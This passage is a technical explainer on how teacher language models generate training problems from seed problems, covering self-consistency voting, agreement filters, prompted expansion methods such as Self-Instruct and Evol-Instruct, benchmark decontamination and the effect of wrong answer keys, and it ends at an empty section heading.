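# Training data generated by teacher models: seed problems, prompted expansion and agreement filtering

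## What teacher-generated training data is and how the pipeline runs

Teacher-generated training data is text that one language model writes and developers use to train another. A language model is a program that learns from examples to predict the next piece of a text. To train a model in mathematics, science or programming, developers usually start from existing problems, called seed problems. They show some of these to a strong model, the teacher, and instruct it to write new ones, which it or a second teacher then solves. They use the new problems and solutions to train the student, a model that may be smaller than the teacher or an exact copy of it. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from a course on post-training (the stage that follows a model's first training on raw text), defines the broader term, synthetic data, as any training data that comes at least partly from another AI model.

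Human experts check few of the answers. Many developers instead have the teacher solve each new problem several times and keep the problem in the dataset only if enough of the answers match. The main question about such data is how reliably this agreement indicates a correct answer.

### Why checked problems run short

A training problem is most useful when a computer can check the answer. Someone has to write the problem, solve it, and reduce the solution to a number, an option letter or a set of software tests. Few people can do this for hard material, and they are expensive. In *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) paid mathematicians between 36 and 3,623 US dollars per accepted question for a new benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. A question in the hardest tier often took its author a day or more, and reviewers still had to correct 87 items. The finished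 benchmark has 1,141 questions. These prices are near the top of the range because a benchmark requires more care than a training set, but a training set needs tens or hundreds of thousands of problems.

Collecting what people have already written is cheaper. *Big-Math* (2025) assembled more than 250,000 questions with checkable answers from open datasets. According to its introduction, researchers previously had to choose between small human-written collections and large machine-made ones of uncertain quality.

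A fixed set of problems also becomes less useful as a model improves, and this happens sooner with stronger models. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) examined a small model that had already trained for over 20,000 GPU-hours on a mix of 136,000 checkable problems. Only about a quarter of those problems were still useful for training, because the model either always solved or always failed each of the others. Under the same training recipe, one weaker model improved steadily for more than two thousand steps, while a stronger one stalled after about three hundred.

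### What a teacher supplies, and what distillation means

A teacher can write the problem, the final answer and the reasoning trace, which is the step-by-step text before the answer. It does so for a small fraction of what a human would charge. Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models*, cite an early comparison in which people charged 221 to 300 dollars to label 3,000 sentences by sentiment and GPT-3 produced as many for 14.37 dollars. A classifier reached 88% accuracy after training on the 3,000 human examples, but only 76% after training on 6,000 from GPT-3. Teachers have improved a great deal since, and Lambert says synthetic data became reliable enough for post-training when GPT-4-class models arrived. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, give another argument for machine-made data, unrelated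 to cost. Once a model matches its human supervisors in some domain, their feedback may no longer carry enough information to improve it.

A teacher model can write problems far faster than anyone can establish the correct answers. Lu and colleagues describe rStar-Coder, a programming dataset built by expanding 37,700 expert-written problems into 1,656,000 new ones. The pipeline produced test cases for only 380,000 of the new problems, fewer than one in four.

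People call the transfer from teacher to student distillation, but they use the word in two senses. In the technical sense, which goes back to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean in 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In today's looser sense, developers train a weaker model on text that a stronger one produced. The looser sense applies here because the data contains only text, not probabilities.

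### Sampling at a temperature, and self-consistency

Asking a model the same question twice is informative only if the model can answer differently. At each step it assigns every candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, and a setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how those scores become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at temperature $T=1$ one token has probability 0.7 and the only alternative has probability 0.3. The more likely token's probability rises to about 0.84 at $T=0.5$ and falls to about 0.60 at $T=2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the model always takes the top-scoring token (greedy decoding) and writes the same solution every time. At moderate temperatures, a difference of one token early on can change the rest of the solution.

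Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned this variation into a method for answering questions. It involved no training. They prompted a model with a few worked examples so that it would reason in steps, sampled many solutions at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, and then ignored the reasoning and took the most common final answer:

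$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here $a_i$ is the final answer of the $i$-th of $m$ samples, and the sum counts how many samples gave the answer $a$. In one of their questions, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. Greedy decoding gave 40, but two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, by different reasoning.

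With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM-540B improved from 56.5% to 74.4% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. UL2-20B, a much weaker model, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. The method was based on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, however varied, lead to the same final answer more often than incorrect ones do. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples backing the winning answer tracked accuracy closely, so a low share could indicate that the model was unsure.

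A vote can pick the right answer even when most samples are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time but whose wrong answers are scattered, so the right answer still wins. If seven wrong answers each get 10% of the samples, for instance, the right answer leads with 30%. But if a single wrong answer gets 40%, it will tend to win, and drawing more samples makes that more likely. The guide's statement that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples can therefore hold as an average over many questions, but it fails for any question where the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

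Wang and colleagues suggested that self-consistency might also produce better training data. Seven months later, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested this with PaLM-540B in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They sampled 32 solutions to each training question, kept every solution that reached the majority answer, and trained the same model on them without using the true answers. Its GSM8K score, with voting at test time, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. They also prompted the model with lists of existing questions, had it add new ones, and kept those it answered with high agreement. Their method already included most of the later pipeline, with one model as both teacher and student.

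### The pipeline from seeds to student

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes a typical modern run. The seeds were multiple-choice questions from a public collection, the auxiliary training set of the MMLU benchmark. For each seed, NVIDIA prompted Qwen3-235B-A22B, a Chinese open-weight model, to write several similar questions of the same format and difficulty, with answer options. This practice is called prompted expansion, and Self-Instruct popularized it in 2022. Prompts can also request larger changes to the seeds. For *VibeThinker-3B* (2026), seeds were rewritten to combine concepts, change constraints or change what the question asks for.

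A second teacher, DeepSeek-V3, then solved every new question several times independently. NVIDIA took the most common choice as the answer and discarded solutions that disagreed. *MatVerse* (2026), which presents a model for materials science, sampled ten solutions per generated problem and preferred to keep only one from the majority, with a complete reasoning trace. An agreement filter keeps or drops problems based on how many of their answers agree, with requirements ranging from a simple majority to unanimity. All such filters need final answers that a program can compare, so multiple-choice and numerical problems dominate this kind of data and proofs are rare.

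The next step is to remove duplicates. When NVIDIA generated programming exercises from prompts as bare as "Write a function", the output was highly repetitive. To find the duplicates, NVIDIA had a model give each exercise a title of five to eight words, then compared the titles.

Developers also have to remove training data that resembles the questions they will later use to test the student, since otherwise a high score might reflect memorization. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes dropping any prompt that shares 14 consecutive tokens or words with the test set. This catches copies but misses test questions that the teacher has reworded. For its programming exercises, NVIDIA also converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and discarded any text whose similarity to a benchmark item was above 0.8.

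The multiple-choice run ended with about 3.5 million questions, or 1.6 billion tokens. NVIDIA used them in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. Developers more often use such data after pretraining, through one of two methods that use the stored answer very differently.

### The stored answer as text to imitate and as a grading key

In supervised fine-tuning the student learns to reproduce the teacher's text. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training minimises as

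$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right]$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ is the teacher's reasoning trace followed by its final answer, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$ is the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the teacher's next token. The stored answer is simply the last stretch of $y$. It may take up five tokens out of several thousand, and in this standard form every token carries the same weight, so a trace that blunders its way to a correct answer is as much a model to copy as a sound one.

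Lambert connects this to distillation in the technical sense. If $q$ is the teacher's distribution over texts and $p$ the student's, the cross-entropy between them is $H(q,p) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p)$. The first term depends only on the teacher, so training the student can reduce only the second, which measures how far the student departs from the teacher. Fine-tuning on unfiltered teacher text therefore moves the student towards everything the teacher tends to write, including its mistakes.

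Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, leaves the writing to the student. The student attempts a problem, a program checks the attempt $y$, and the reward is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In *Socratic-Geo* (2026), a system for geometry, the student makes several attempts at each problem and receives a one for each correct attempt and a zero for the rest. An attempt at a generated problem is correct if its final answer matches the stored one. Training then makes rewarded attempts more likely. This method doesn't require a teacher's trace.

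A wrong stored answer adds one bad example to a fine-tuning set, but in reinforcement learning it causes correct attempts to earn nothing and attempts that make the same mistake to earn the reward. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports incorrect and inconsistent answer keys in its own reinforcement-learning data. When a strong model re-solved the questions, about 80% of the keys matched its first attempt and another 8% matched at least one of four further attempts. The remaining 12% or so matched none of the five, though some of those keys may be correct answers to questions that were too hard for the checking model.

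The harm done by a wrong answer key also depends on the student. Lu and colleagues count a problem as effective only when some of the student's attempts succeed and others fail, because uniform results carry no training signal. By that reasoning, a wrong key that the student never matches does little more than waste computing time, but one that matches a wrong answer the student already gives now and then is dangerous.

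### Four recurring benchmarks

Studies of teacher-generated data mostly judge the student by its score on a few public tests:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic, with 1,319 in the test set.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a larger set drawn from high-school competitions.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, 30 problems a year, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer.
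- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts at graduate level.

Son and colleagues note that GSM8K and MATH no longer separate the strongest models well. Both are still used for small student models. AIME is harder, but it is so small that one problem counts for 3.3 percentage points. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that adding its multiple-choice data raised the AIME 2024 score from 53.3 to 56.7, which is equivalent to solving one more problem. The same data raised the MMLU score from 77.22 to 77.51.

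### How widely developers use it

Lambert thinks synthetic data has largely won out over human data for supervised fine-tuning. Human judgments keep more of their value in preference data, where people compare two responses, and in evaluation. Well-known open datasets have grown from Stanford's Alpaca (2023), with 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, to Tülu 3 (2024), with about a million prompts and 500 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3 (2025), with 1.2 million prompts and 10 billion tokens. Between the last two, the number of prompts hardly grew, but the text per prompt rose from roughly 500 tokens to more than 8,000, mostly because of long reasoning traces.

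Developers often use the same few teachers. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) took the reasoning traces for its science data from GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. *EngGPT2* (2026) reused an existing NVIDIA collection written by Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Any errors those teachers made in the collection could therefore reach students at companies that never ran the teachers.

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes developers who apply the method to their own models. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained six specialist models by reinforcement learning and then fine-tuned one general model on their outputs. MAI-Thinking-1 combines three specialists in a similar way. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra use a newer technique in which the student writes the text and more than ten teachers score it token by token, so the final stage relies less on stored teacher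 solutions.

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert thinks that fine-tuning on teacher text accounts for a shrinking share of a finished model's performance as reinforcement learning contributes more. He still sees it as a key step for giving a model its first reasoning habits or moving it into a new domain, with datasets on the order of a million prompts. He writes that the hardest part of this step is now often getting the prompts rather than good completions.

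## Seed problems: where they come from and what they determine

To generate new prompts, a developer first chooses existing problems, called seeds, to show the teacher. The seeds largely determine the subject of the new problems. They also influence the format, difficulty and type of answer, but the accompanying instructions can override that influence. The wording, setting and numbers come mostly from the teacher.

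In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, a seed is a short record with a problem description, sometimes a label for the field, and sometimes a reference solution. The teacher turns scientific and algorithmic problems into tasks for a model to carry out at the command line. Each task takes its content from the seed and its command-line format from the prompt. *Autodata* (2026) uses seeds mainly for form, giving each question-writing model example problems to match in difficulty and format. The prompt sets the type of answer, ruling out bare integers because they are too easy to guess and real numbers because rounding could interfere with comparing answers.

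Developers can also control the answer type by discarding seeds. *Hermes* (2026), which makes new problems by splitting or chaining old ones, first dropped every seed whose answer was a list or a tuple, leaving 903 seeds. For a test set made the same way, it computed each stored answer from the seeds' answers. This avoids relying on a teacher's solution, but any error in a seed's answer carries over to the new problem's stored answer.

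Difficulty is harder to control. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, measured the difficulty of each seed for a student model, and of the problem a teacher wrote from it. The two scores were only weakly related within individual pairs, because the teacher might simplify one seed and complicate the next. But the median difficulty of a generated set closely followed the median of its seeds. A developer can therefore make a dataset harder by choosing harder seeds, but any particular seed may not produce a hard problem.

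### Kinds of seed, and generation without one

Expert-collected seeds are scarce, but they can make it possible to generate training problems in a field that has almost no public ones. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, started from 340 expert-collected questions about 17 corporate credit agreements and produced more than 14,000 usable training problems in finance. Training on them raised a small Qwen model's score from 32.4% to 39.3% on one financial benchmark and from 65.9% to 68.3% on another. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) expanded each seed much further, using a teacher to write 999 versions of each of a handful of GSM8K problems, but so few seeds leave little variety.

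Benchmark training sets are a more common source of seeds, since they are free and come with checked answers. MetaMath and OpenMathInstruct-2, two large collections of generated mathematics problems, were both built from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. Competition archives offer harder problems, and one of them, NuminaMath, has 853,000.

When the seed is a passage from a website or textbook, the teacher has to find a question in it. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, gave GPT-4o-mini snippets of mathematical text and asked for questions with checkable answers, like those in the USA Mathematical Olympiad or the Putnam exam, although both contests ask for proofs. Textbook exercises need more preparation, since one about "this mineral" can't be answered without the earlier paragraph that describes the mineral. For organic chemistry, Guha and colleagues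 had one model transcribe the pages and GPT-4o-mini extract the questions, add missing context and discard those that still could not be answered. This produced 46,200 questions.

A seed can also be just a topic and a difficulty level. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) uses two kinds of seeds. One kind is human-written problems, some from teaching material that a program finds among physics preprints. The other kind pairs a physics topic with a target difficulty, from advanced undergraduate to postgraduate. The list of topics ensures breadth and reduces overlap between the problems.

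With some methods, such as Magpie and WarriorCoder, developers use no seeds. They prompt a chat model directly and collect the questions it writes. *QAQ* (2026) found that seedless output can include entries that don't belong, such as "Hi!" paired with an incoherent reply in a programming dataset. It also found that a well-chosen quarter of the data trained a student as well as the full set. Without seeds, the range of questions depends on what the teacher tends to write, and the developer has no original collection to compare it with.

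### The OpenThoughts comparison

In the OpenThoughts project, Guha and colleagues compared 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science. Humans wrote some of the questions, and teacher models generated others, either from seeds or with hardly any. The researchers took 31,600 questions from each source, repeating questions if it had fewer, and had DeepSeek-R1 write a new solution to every question, even if an answer already existed. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the same student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each set and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks: three in mathematics, three in programming and two in science. Since the solver, the student and the number of examples were the same each time, differences in the average should come mostly from the questions. However, small sources were at a disadvantage because their questions had to be repeated.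 Each question in one biology set of only 1,200 appeared about 26 times.

The differences were large. Among programming sources, a forum for puzzles solved in as few characters as possible gave the best average, 38.8, and a set of database queries gave the worst, 21.6. Averages ranged from 24.4 to 38.1 for mathematics and from 21.9 to 34.3 for science. The student's published scores on the same eight tests before this training average about 31, so training on the worst sources made it clearly worse.

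Neither human-written nor generated questions had a clear advantage. On the mathematics benchmarks, the best generated source scored 58.8 and the human-written NuminaMath 58.5, a difference well within the noise. In science, physics questions from a public forum had the highest overall average, but biology questions from a sister forum were near the bottom. Sources with little or no seed material were just as uneven. Magpie's programming questions scored 12.3 on the programming tests, less than half the puzzle forum's score. KodCode, which Guha and colleagues describe as fully synthetic, scored 23.9 and had the third-best overall average among programming sources.

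Two results in the comparison come close to a controlled test of seeds. Guha and colleagues ran the MetaMath pipeline twice with GPT-4o-mini. The student scored 48.4 on the mathematics benchmarks with the original GSM8K and MATH seeds, and 56.3 with competition problems as seeds. In OpenMathInstruct-2, questions from the whole collection gave 55.2, and those generated from MATH alone gave 58.8. Both results suggest that grade-school seeds lowered the student's scores. But harder seeds did not always help. When Guha and colleagues applied OpenMathInstruct's question-writing step to competition problems, the score was 57.1, no better than with MATH seeds. The three mathematics benchmarks were MATH-500 and two contests, which favours seeds of the same kind.

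They next tested whether variety helps. They ranked the sources in each field, took equal shares from the best 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, and kept the total at 31,600 questions. The student's averages over all eight benchmarks were:

| Sources mixed | Programming | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 37.6 | 33.6 |
| 2 | 41.3 | 34.3 | 33.7 |
| 4 | 38.6 | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| 8 | 37.0 | 35.8 | 31.1 |
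| 16 | 36.4 | 33.8 | 30.8 |

One or two sources beat sixteen in every field. Guha and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than the diversity that comes from mixing sources. But each added source ranked lower than the ones before it, so the experiment shows only that variety did not make up for weaker questions. It did not test mixing sixteen equally good sources. In mathematics, eight sources did better than two, so results did not fall steadily as sources were added. For the final dataset, Guha and colleagues used one source for mathematics and two each for programming and science.

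### Seeds that are too easy or too hard

These results are for supervised fine-tuning, where the student can learn from a teacher's solution even if it could never have found that solution itself. In reinforcement learning, the student has to succeed sometimes on its own. Lu, Kumar and colleagues measured how often this happens by having GPT-OSS 120B attempt about 78,000 openly available mathematics problems eight times each, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. The problems came from four collections that include popular reinforcement-learning sets. The model had mixed results on only 12.2% of them. It failed all eight attempts on 6.3% and solved the rest every time, so it could learn nothing from roughly 88% of the problems.

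The reason is that this kind of training compares the attempts at a problem with one another. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$ (1 or 0), its advantage among $N$ attempts is

$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If six of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.75, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. The eight attempts then use computing time without providing any signal for training the model.

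Eight attempts are a small sample, so a problem in the 88% is not necessarily useless. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$. At $p=0.9$ this is about 57%. In the other 43% of tests, the model gets all eight attempts right and appears to have mastered a problem that it gets wrong one time in ten.

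A problem's difficulty label also depends on the model used and its token limit. In a subset of 15,470 problems, switching from GPT-5-nano to GPT-OSS 120B moved 32.3% of them between the never-solved, mixed and always-solved groups. Raising GPT-OSS 120B's limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share it never solved from 33.1% to 10.6%, so many of the problems that had seemed hard were ones it lacked the tokens to finish.

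Discarding the uninformative problems works fairly well. Training on the full pool raised GPT-OSS 120B's average on eight mathematics benchmarks from 61.2 to 62.3. Training only on problems with mixed results and at least one correct solution within the token limit raised it to 67.0. But this filter also discards the problems that the model can't yet solve, which show what it lacks.

Lu, Kumar and colleagues argue that such problems are still valuable as seeds, because a correct solution to a hard problem identifies the reasoning steps the model needs to learn and how they fit together, and so can serve as a specification for new problems. To test this, they took 98 problems that GPT-OSS 120B had failed on every attempt without reaching the output limit, and collected correct solutions from five stronger models. For each problem, they had a teacher write one simpler problem that used some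 of the same steps. They then put the simpler problem and its solution in GPT-OSS 120B's prompt and asked the original question again. The model solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once, and its average accuracy rose from zero to 46.9%.

Luck explains a little of this improvement, but the gain is too large to be due to chance alone. Retrying without help produced at least one success on 9.5% of a larger set of about 1,250 never-solved problems. The test did not include a comparison with unrelated worked examples, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the matching steps. For 43 of the problems, at least two of the stronger models had found a correct solution, and in 90.7% of these cases the solutions followed the same or a compatible plan. The specification therefore seems to come more from the problem than from any one teacher's style.

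A problem may also look hard only because its stored answer is wrong. Lu, Kumar and colleagues therefore discard a seed if none of their teachers can reproduce its answer. This removes most seeds with wrong answers, but one will remain if a teacher makes the same mistake. They also found that training on variations a teacher wrote when simply asked for them was no better than training on the seeds themselves, so *MagicBeanStalk* breaks each seed into easier parts and builds new problems from those.

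### Choosing seeds by the student's current weaknesses

Since difficulty depends on the student, the best seeds will change as the student learns. Kessler and colleagues tested whether it helps to keep choosing new ones. In each round, the student answers the available seed questions, a scoring rule picks 1,000 of them, and a teacher writes and solves a new question based on each. The student then starts again from its original state and trains on everything generated so far. They tested this on four reasoning tasks, each with a different student of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and mostly with GPT-4o as the teacher.

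The rule that won most often was also one of the cheapest. It picks the questions on which the student is least sure of its own answer $\hat{y}$, as measured by

$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{j=1}^{|\hat{y}|} \log \pi_\theta(\hat{y}_j \mid \hat{y}_{<j}, x)$$

This is the fine-tuning loss averaged over tokens, computed on the student's text instead of the teacher's. A high score means the student gave low probability to the words it wrote. The rule doesn't need a correct answer, and using the true answer in place of the student's text worked less well. Having the teacher grade the student's answers used far more teacher tokens and was no more effective. Selecting by scores from a separate reward model, a network that rates answers, did worse than selecting at random on an arithmetic puzzle called Game of 24, probably because the puzzle was unlike anything in that model's training.

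Random selection needed between 33% and 100% more data to match the best rule. That range somewhat overstates the advantage of selection rules, because it compares random selection with whichever rule turned out best on each task, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. Selecting seeds by the student's uncertainty also tends to miss those that could correct its confident errors, because they get low uncertainty scores.

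### Test problems among the seeds

Choosing seeds that resemble a benchmark raises the risk of including its test questions. This can easily happen with competition problems, which circulate in many collections, and the teacher will then write training problems based on the test questions. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) also found GSM8K and MMLU questions repeated word for word in its generated text, though in only 17 of 159.6 million documents.

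*Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) distinguishes four degrees of leakage: exact copies, paraphrases, problems on closely related topics, and problems that need the same pattern of reasoning. The first two are clearly contamination, but the last two are harder to judge because developers also hope to get such problems from a benchmark's training set. A student trained on them may have learned a useful skill, but its score will be a weaker measure of how it handles unfamiliar problems.

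Most checks look for shared wording, in the form of a run of $n$ consecutive tokens (an n-gram) that also appears in a test question. Guha and colleagues use $n=13$, together with a second measure for near-copies:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times \frac{\text{LCS}(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

LCS is the length of the longest sequence of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. They discard a training problem if its LCS score with any test question is 75 or more, or if the two share a 13-gram. To tune the check, they planted 3,092 test questions, some exact and some with added text, synonyms or new formatting. The check missed 12 of them and wrongly discarded 1.4% of 3,000 clean questions. Shorter n-grams would catch more rewording, but they found that these also discarded many more clean questions.

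Those planted questions were only lightly altered. Teachers often rewrite questions far more thoroughly, and changing one word in every thirteen is enough to leave no 13-gram intact. *Optimsyn* (2026) therefore also checks meaning when it screens its validation examples, which are kept apart from the training data. The check compares texts as lists of numbers, as NVIDIA's does for its programming exercises, and removes any validation example too close to a test question, even if the two share few words. The threshold is again a compromise, because different problems about the same topic also lie close together.

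Low contamination figures for generated data can omit test questions that a model has reworded. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), models rephrased web text, and at most 0.057% of the documents shared a 10-gram with a benchmark. That count would not include a fully reworded test question. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) looked for such rewordings in the training data of Olmo, an open model, and found at least one for most test questions in the benchmarks it examined. Standard decontamination methods removed few of these duplicates. Checking the seeds before they are given to the teacher is therefore safer, because a copied test question still has its original wording then.

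## How a teacher is prompted to turn seeds into new problems

After choosing seeds, a developer has to tell the teacher what to do with them. The simplest instruction is to write something similar. Other prompts request a reworded or harder version, a mixture of several seeds, or a new problem built from the parts of an old one. The choice affects how much a new problem really differs from its seed, and how often it turns out to have no answer. An invented grade-school problem will help to compare the methods:

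> Maya buys 4 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 12 pencils. She gives 18 pencils to her class. How many pencils does she have left?

The answer is 4 × 12 − 18 = 30.

### Imitating a few examples

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, turned imitation into a loop. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with one worked example, and used GPT-3 as both teacher and student. One turn of the loop goes like this:

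1. Draw eight tasks at random from the pool, six written by humans and two written by the model on earlier turns.
2. Show them to the model as examples and have it write new tasks.
3. Have the model write an input and an output for each new task.
4. Discard a task if its wording overlaps too much with any task already in the pool (a ROUGE-L score of 0.7 or more), if it mentions things like images that the model can't handle, or if it fails simple checks such as one on length.
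5. Add the remaining tasks to the pool and start again.

In step 3, the order of input and output matters for classification tasks, where the output is one of a few labels. When GPT-3 wrote the input first for a task about detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote a correct sentence. Wang, Kordi and colleagues therefore had it choose the label first and then write a matching input.

The loop used GPT-3, a far weaker teacher than today's, to produce 52,445 instructions. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and found that 92% described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable.

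The overlap filter also has a gap. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with other words allowed in between. For two texts of equal length, the score is that sequence's share of the words. If the teacher changes only the three numbers in the pencil problem, 22 of its 25 words still match, the score is 0.88, and the filter rejects the copy. But the next version scores only 0.56 and gets through:

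> Omar buys 5 boxes of markers. Each box holds 10 markers. He gives 15 markers to his class. How many markers does he have left?

The student again has to multiply two numbers and subtract a third. This shallow copying is the typical way imitation fails, and a filter that compares words can't reliably prevent it.

In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) still had the teacher imitate seed questions, but had it reason as it worked. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for a reasoning trace.) In plain Self-Instruct, the model writes everything without this reasoning. Their prompt tells the model to act as a question-writing assistant and gives it two seed questions. The new question must be self-contained and about as difficult as the seeds, and may draw on them without copying. Its answer must be a single unambiguous value, such as an integer or a reduced fraction,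 or something else a program can check in one step, such as yes or no. The model then has to solve its question step by step and put the question and the final answer between fixed markers, so that a program can separate them.

The seeds were 893 questions from s1k, a collection of 1,000 difficult reasoning questions, left after removing proofs and other questions without easily checked answers. Small Qwen3 models wrote up to 10,000 new problems from them. The prompt for these problems requires step-by-step reasoning only for the solution, so any planning of the question depends on the model's tendency to reason before it writes. A separate prompt, for requests without a single right answer, tells the model to list what two seeds have in common, make a plan, and then write the new request. Both seeds come from the same category, because pairing a storytelling seed with a programming seed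 could produce an unnatural request.

Writing the problem and the answer together can make the answer easier to find, since the teacher can use the steps by which it constructed the problem. But the teacher may also rely on a condition that it leaves out of the written problem. The stored answer then answers the intended problem rather than the written one, which is one reason Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues compare it with fresh solutions before they keep a problem.

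### Making a seed harder

*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, in which the teacher rewrites one instruction at a time. For each rewrite, a program picks one of six prompts at random. Five of the prompts are for making the instruction harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, making general ideas more specific, requiring more reasoning steps, or adding complicated input such as a block of data. The sixth is for writing a completely new and rarer instruction in the same field.

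The prompt for adding a constraint tells the teacher to make the instruction "a bit harder" for well-known AI systems while keeping it reasonable for humans, and to add only 10 to 20 words. This limit makes the difficulty rise gradually. A dataset full of extremely complex instructions would make the student generalize worse. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the teacher, four rounds of rewriting expanded the Alpaca dataset from 52,000 instructions to 250,000. Human judges preferred the answers of a student trained on 70,000 of these to those of Vicuna, which was trained on 70,000 conversations shared by real users.

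A rewrite counts as a failure under any of four conditions:

- ChatGPT judges that it adds nothing to the original.
- The teacher's reply to it contains "sorry" and is shorter than 80 words.
- The reply consists only of punctuation and very common words.
- The rewrite copies phrases from the prompt, such as "rewritten prompt".

Four rounds on 52,000 instructions produce 208,000 rewrites, or 260,000 instructions including the originals. Since 250,000 remained, these rules seem to have removed only about one rewrite in twenty.

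Applied to the pencil problem, the prompt for adding a constraint might give:

> Maya buys 4 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 12 pencils, but a quarter of the pencils are broken, and she throws those away. She gives 18 pencils to her class. How many pencils does she have left?

This is a sound problem with one more step, and the answer is 18. A second round might give:

> Maya buys 4 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 12 pencils, but a quarter of the pencils are broken, and she throws those away. She gives 18 pencils to her class. Then she shares the rest equally among 4 friends, with none left over. How many pencils does each friend get?

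Maya now has 18 pencils for 4 friends, so she can't share them equally with none left over. The problem is ill-posed, meaning that no answer satisfies all its conditions. The four rules could easily miss this, because the teacher may reply that each friend gets 4.5 pencils.

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models*, give an even simpler example of the same failure, in which a teacher asked to make a simple equation harder requires both a + 5 = 0 and a > 0. Two other common failures are solving the problem instead of rewriting it, and changing a + 2 = 7 to a + 3 = 8, which is no harder. To fix these failures, they have a second model read a sample of rewrites, identify the faults and revise the prompt. In a test with GSM8K problems, a student scored 56.9% after training on the original problems, 61.4% with the Evol-Instruct prompts and 64.4%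 with the automatically revised one. However, they choose between revised prompts by counting failures from signs in the teacher's replies, such as a "thank you" followed by a question, so the count could miss a confident answer to an impossible question.

Ill-posed problems are hard to detect automatically even at primary-school level. In *Elementary Math Word Problem Generation using Large Language Models* (2025), a check for solvability passed 60% of the unsolvable problems and rejected about 12% of the solvable ones. The risk of ill-posed problems is greater when developers aim for problems that models find hard. For *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (2026), researchers prompted a Llama model to write problems based on hypotheses about which mathematical skills models lack. They expected the Llama model to have the same weaknesses, so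 they removed invalid, incomplete and ambiguous problems from its output.

Making problems too hard can hurt the student even when the problems are valid. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) compared Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters over three rounds of Evol-Instruct. The smaller model wrote more complex instructions, and students trained on them did better on an instruction-following test. But performance fell when the rewrites became too complex and hard to understand.

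### Rewriting a seed whose answer is known

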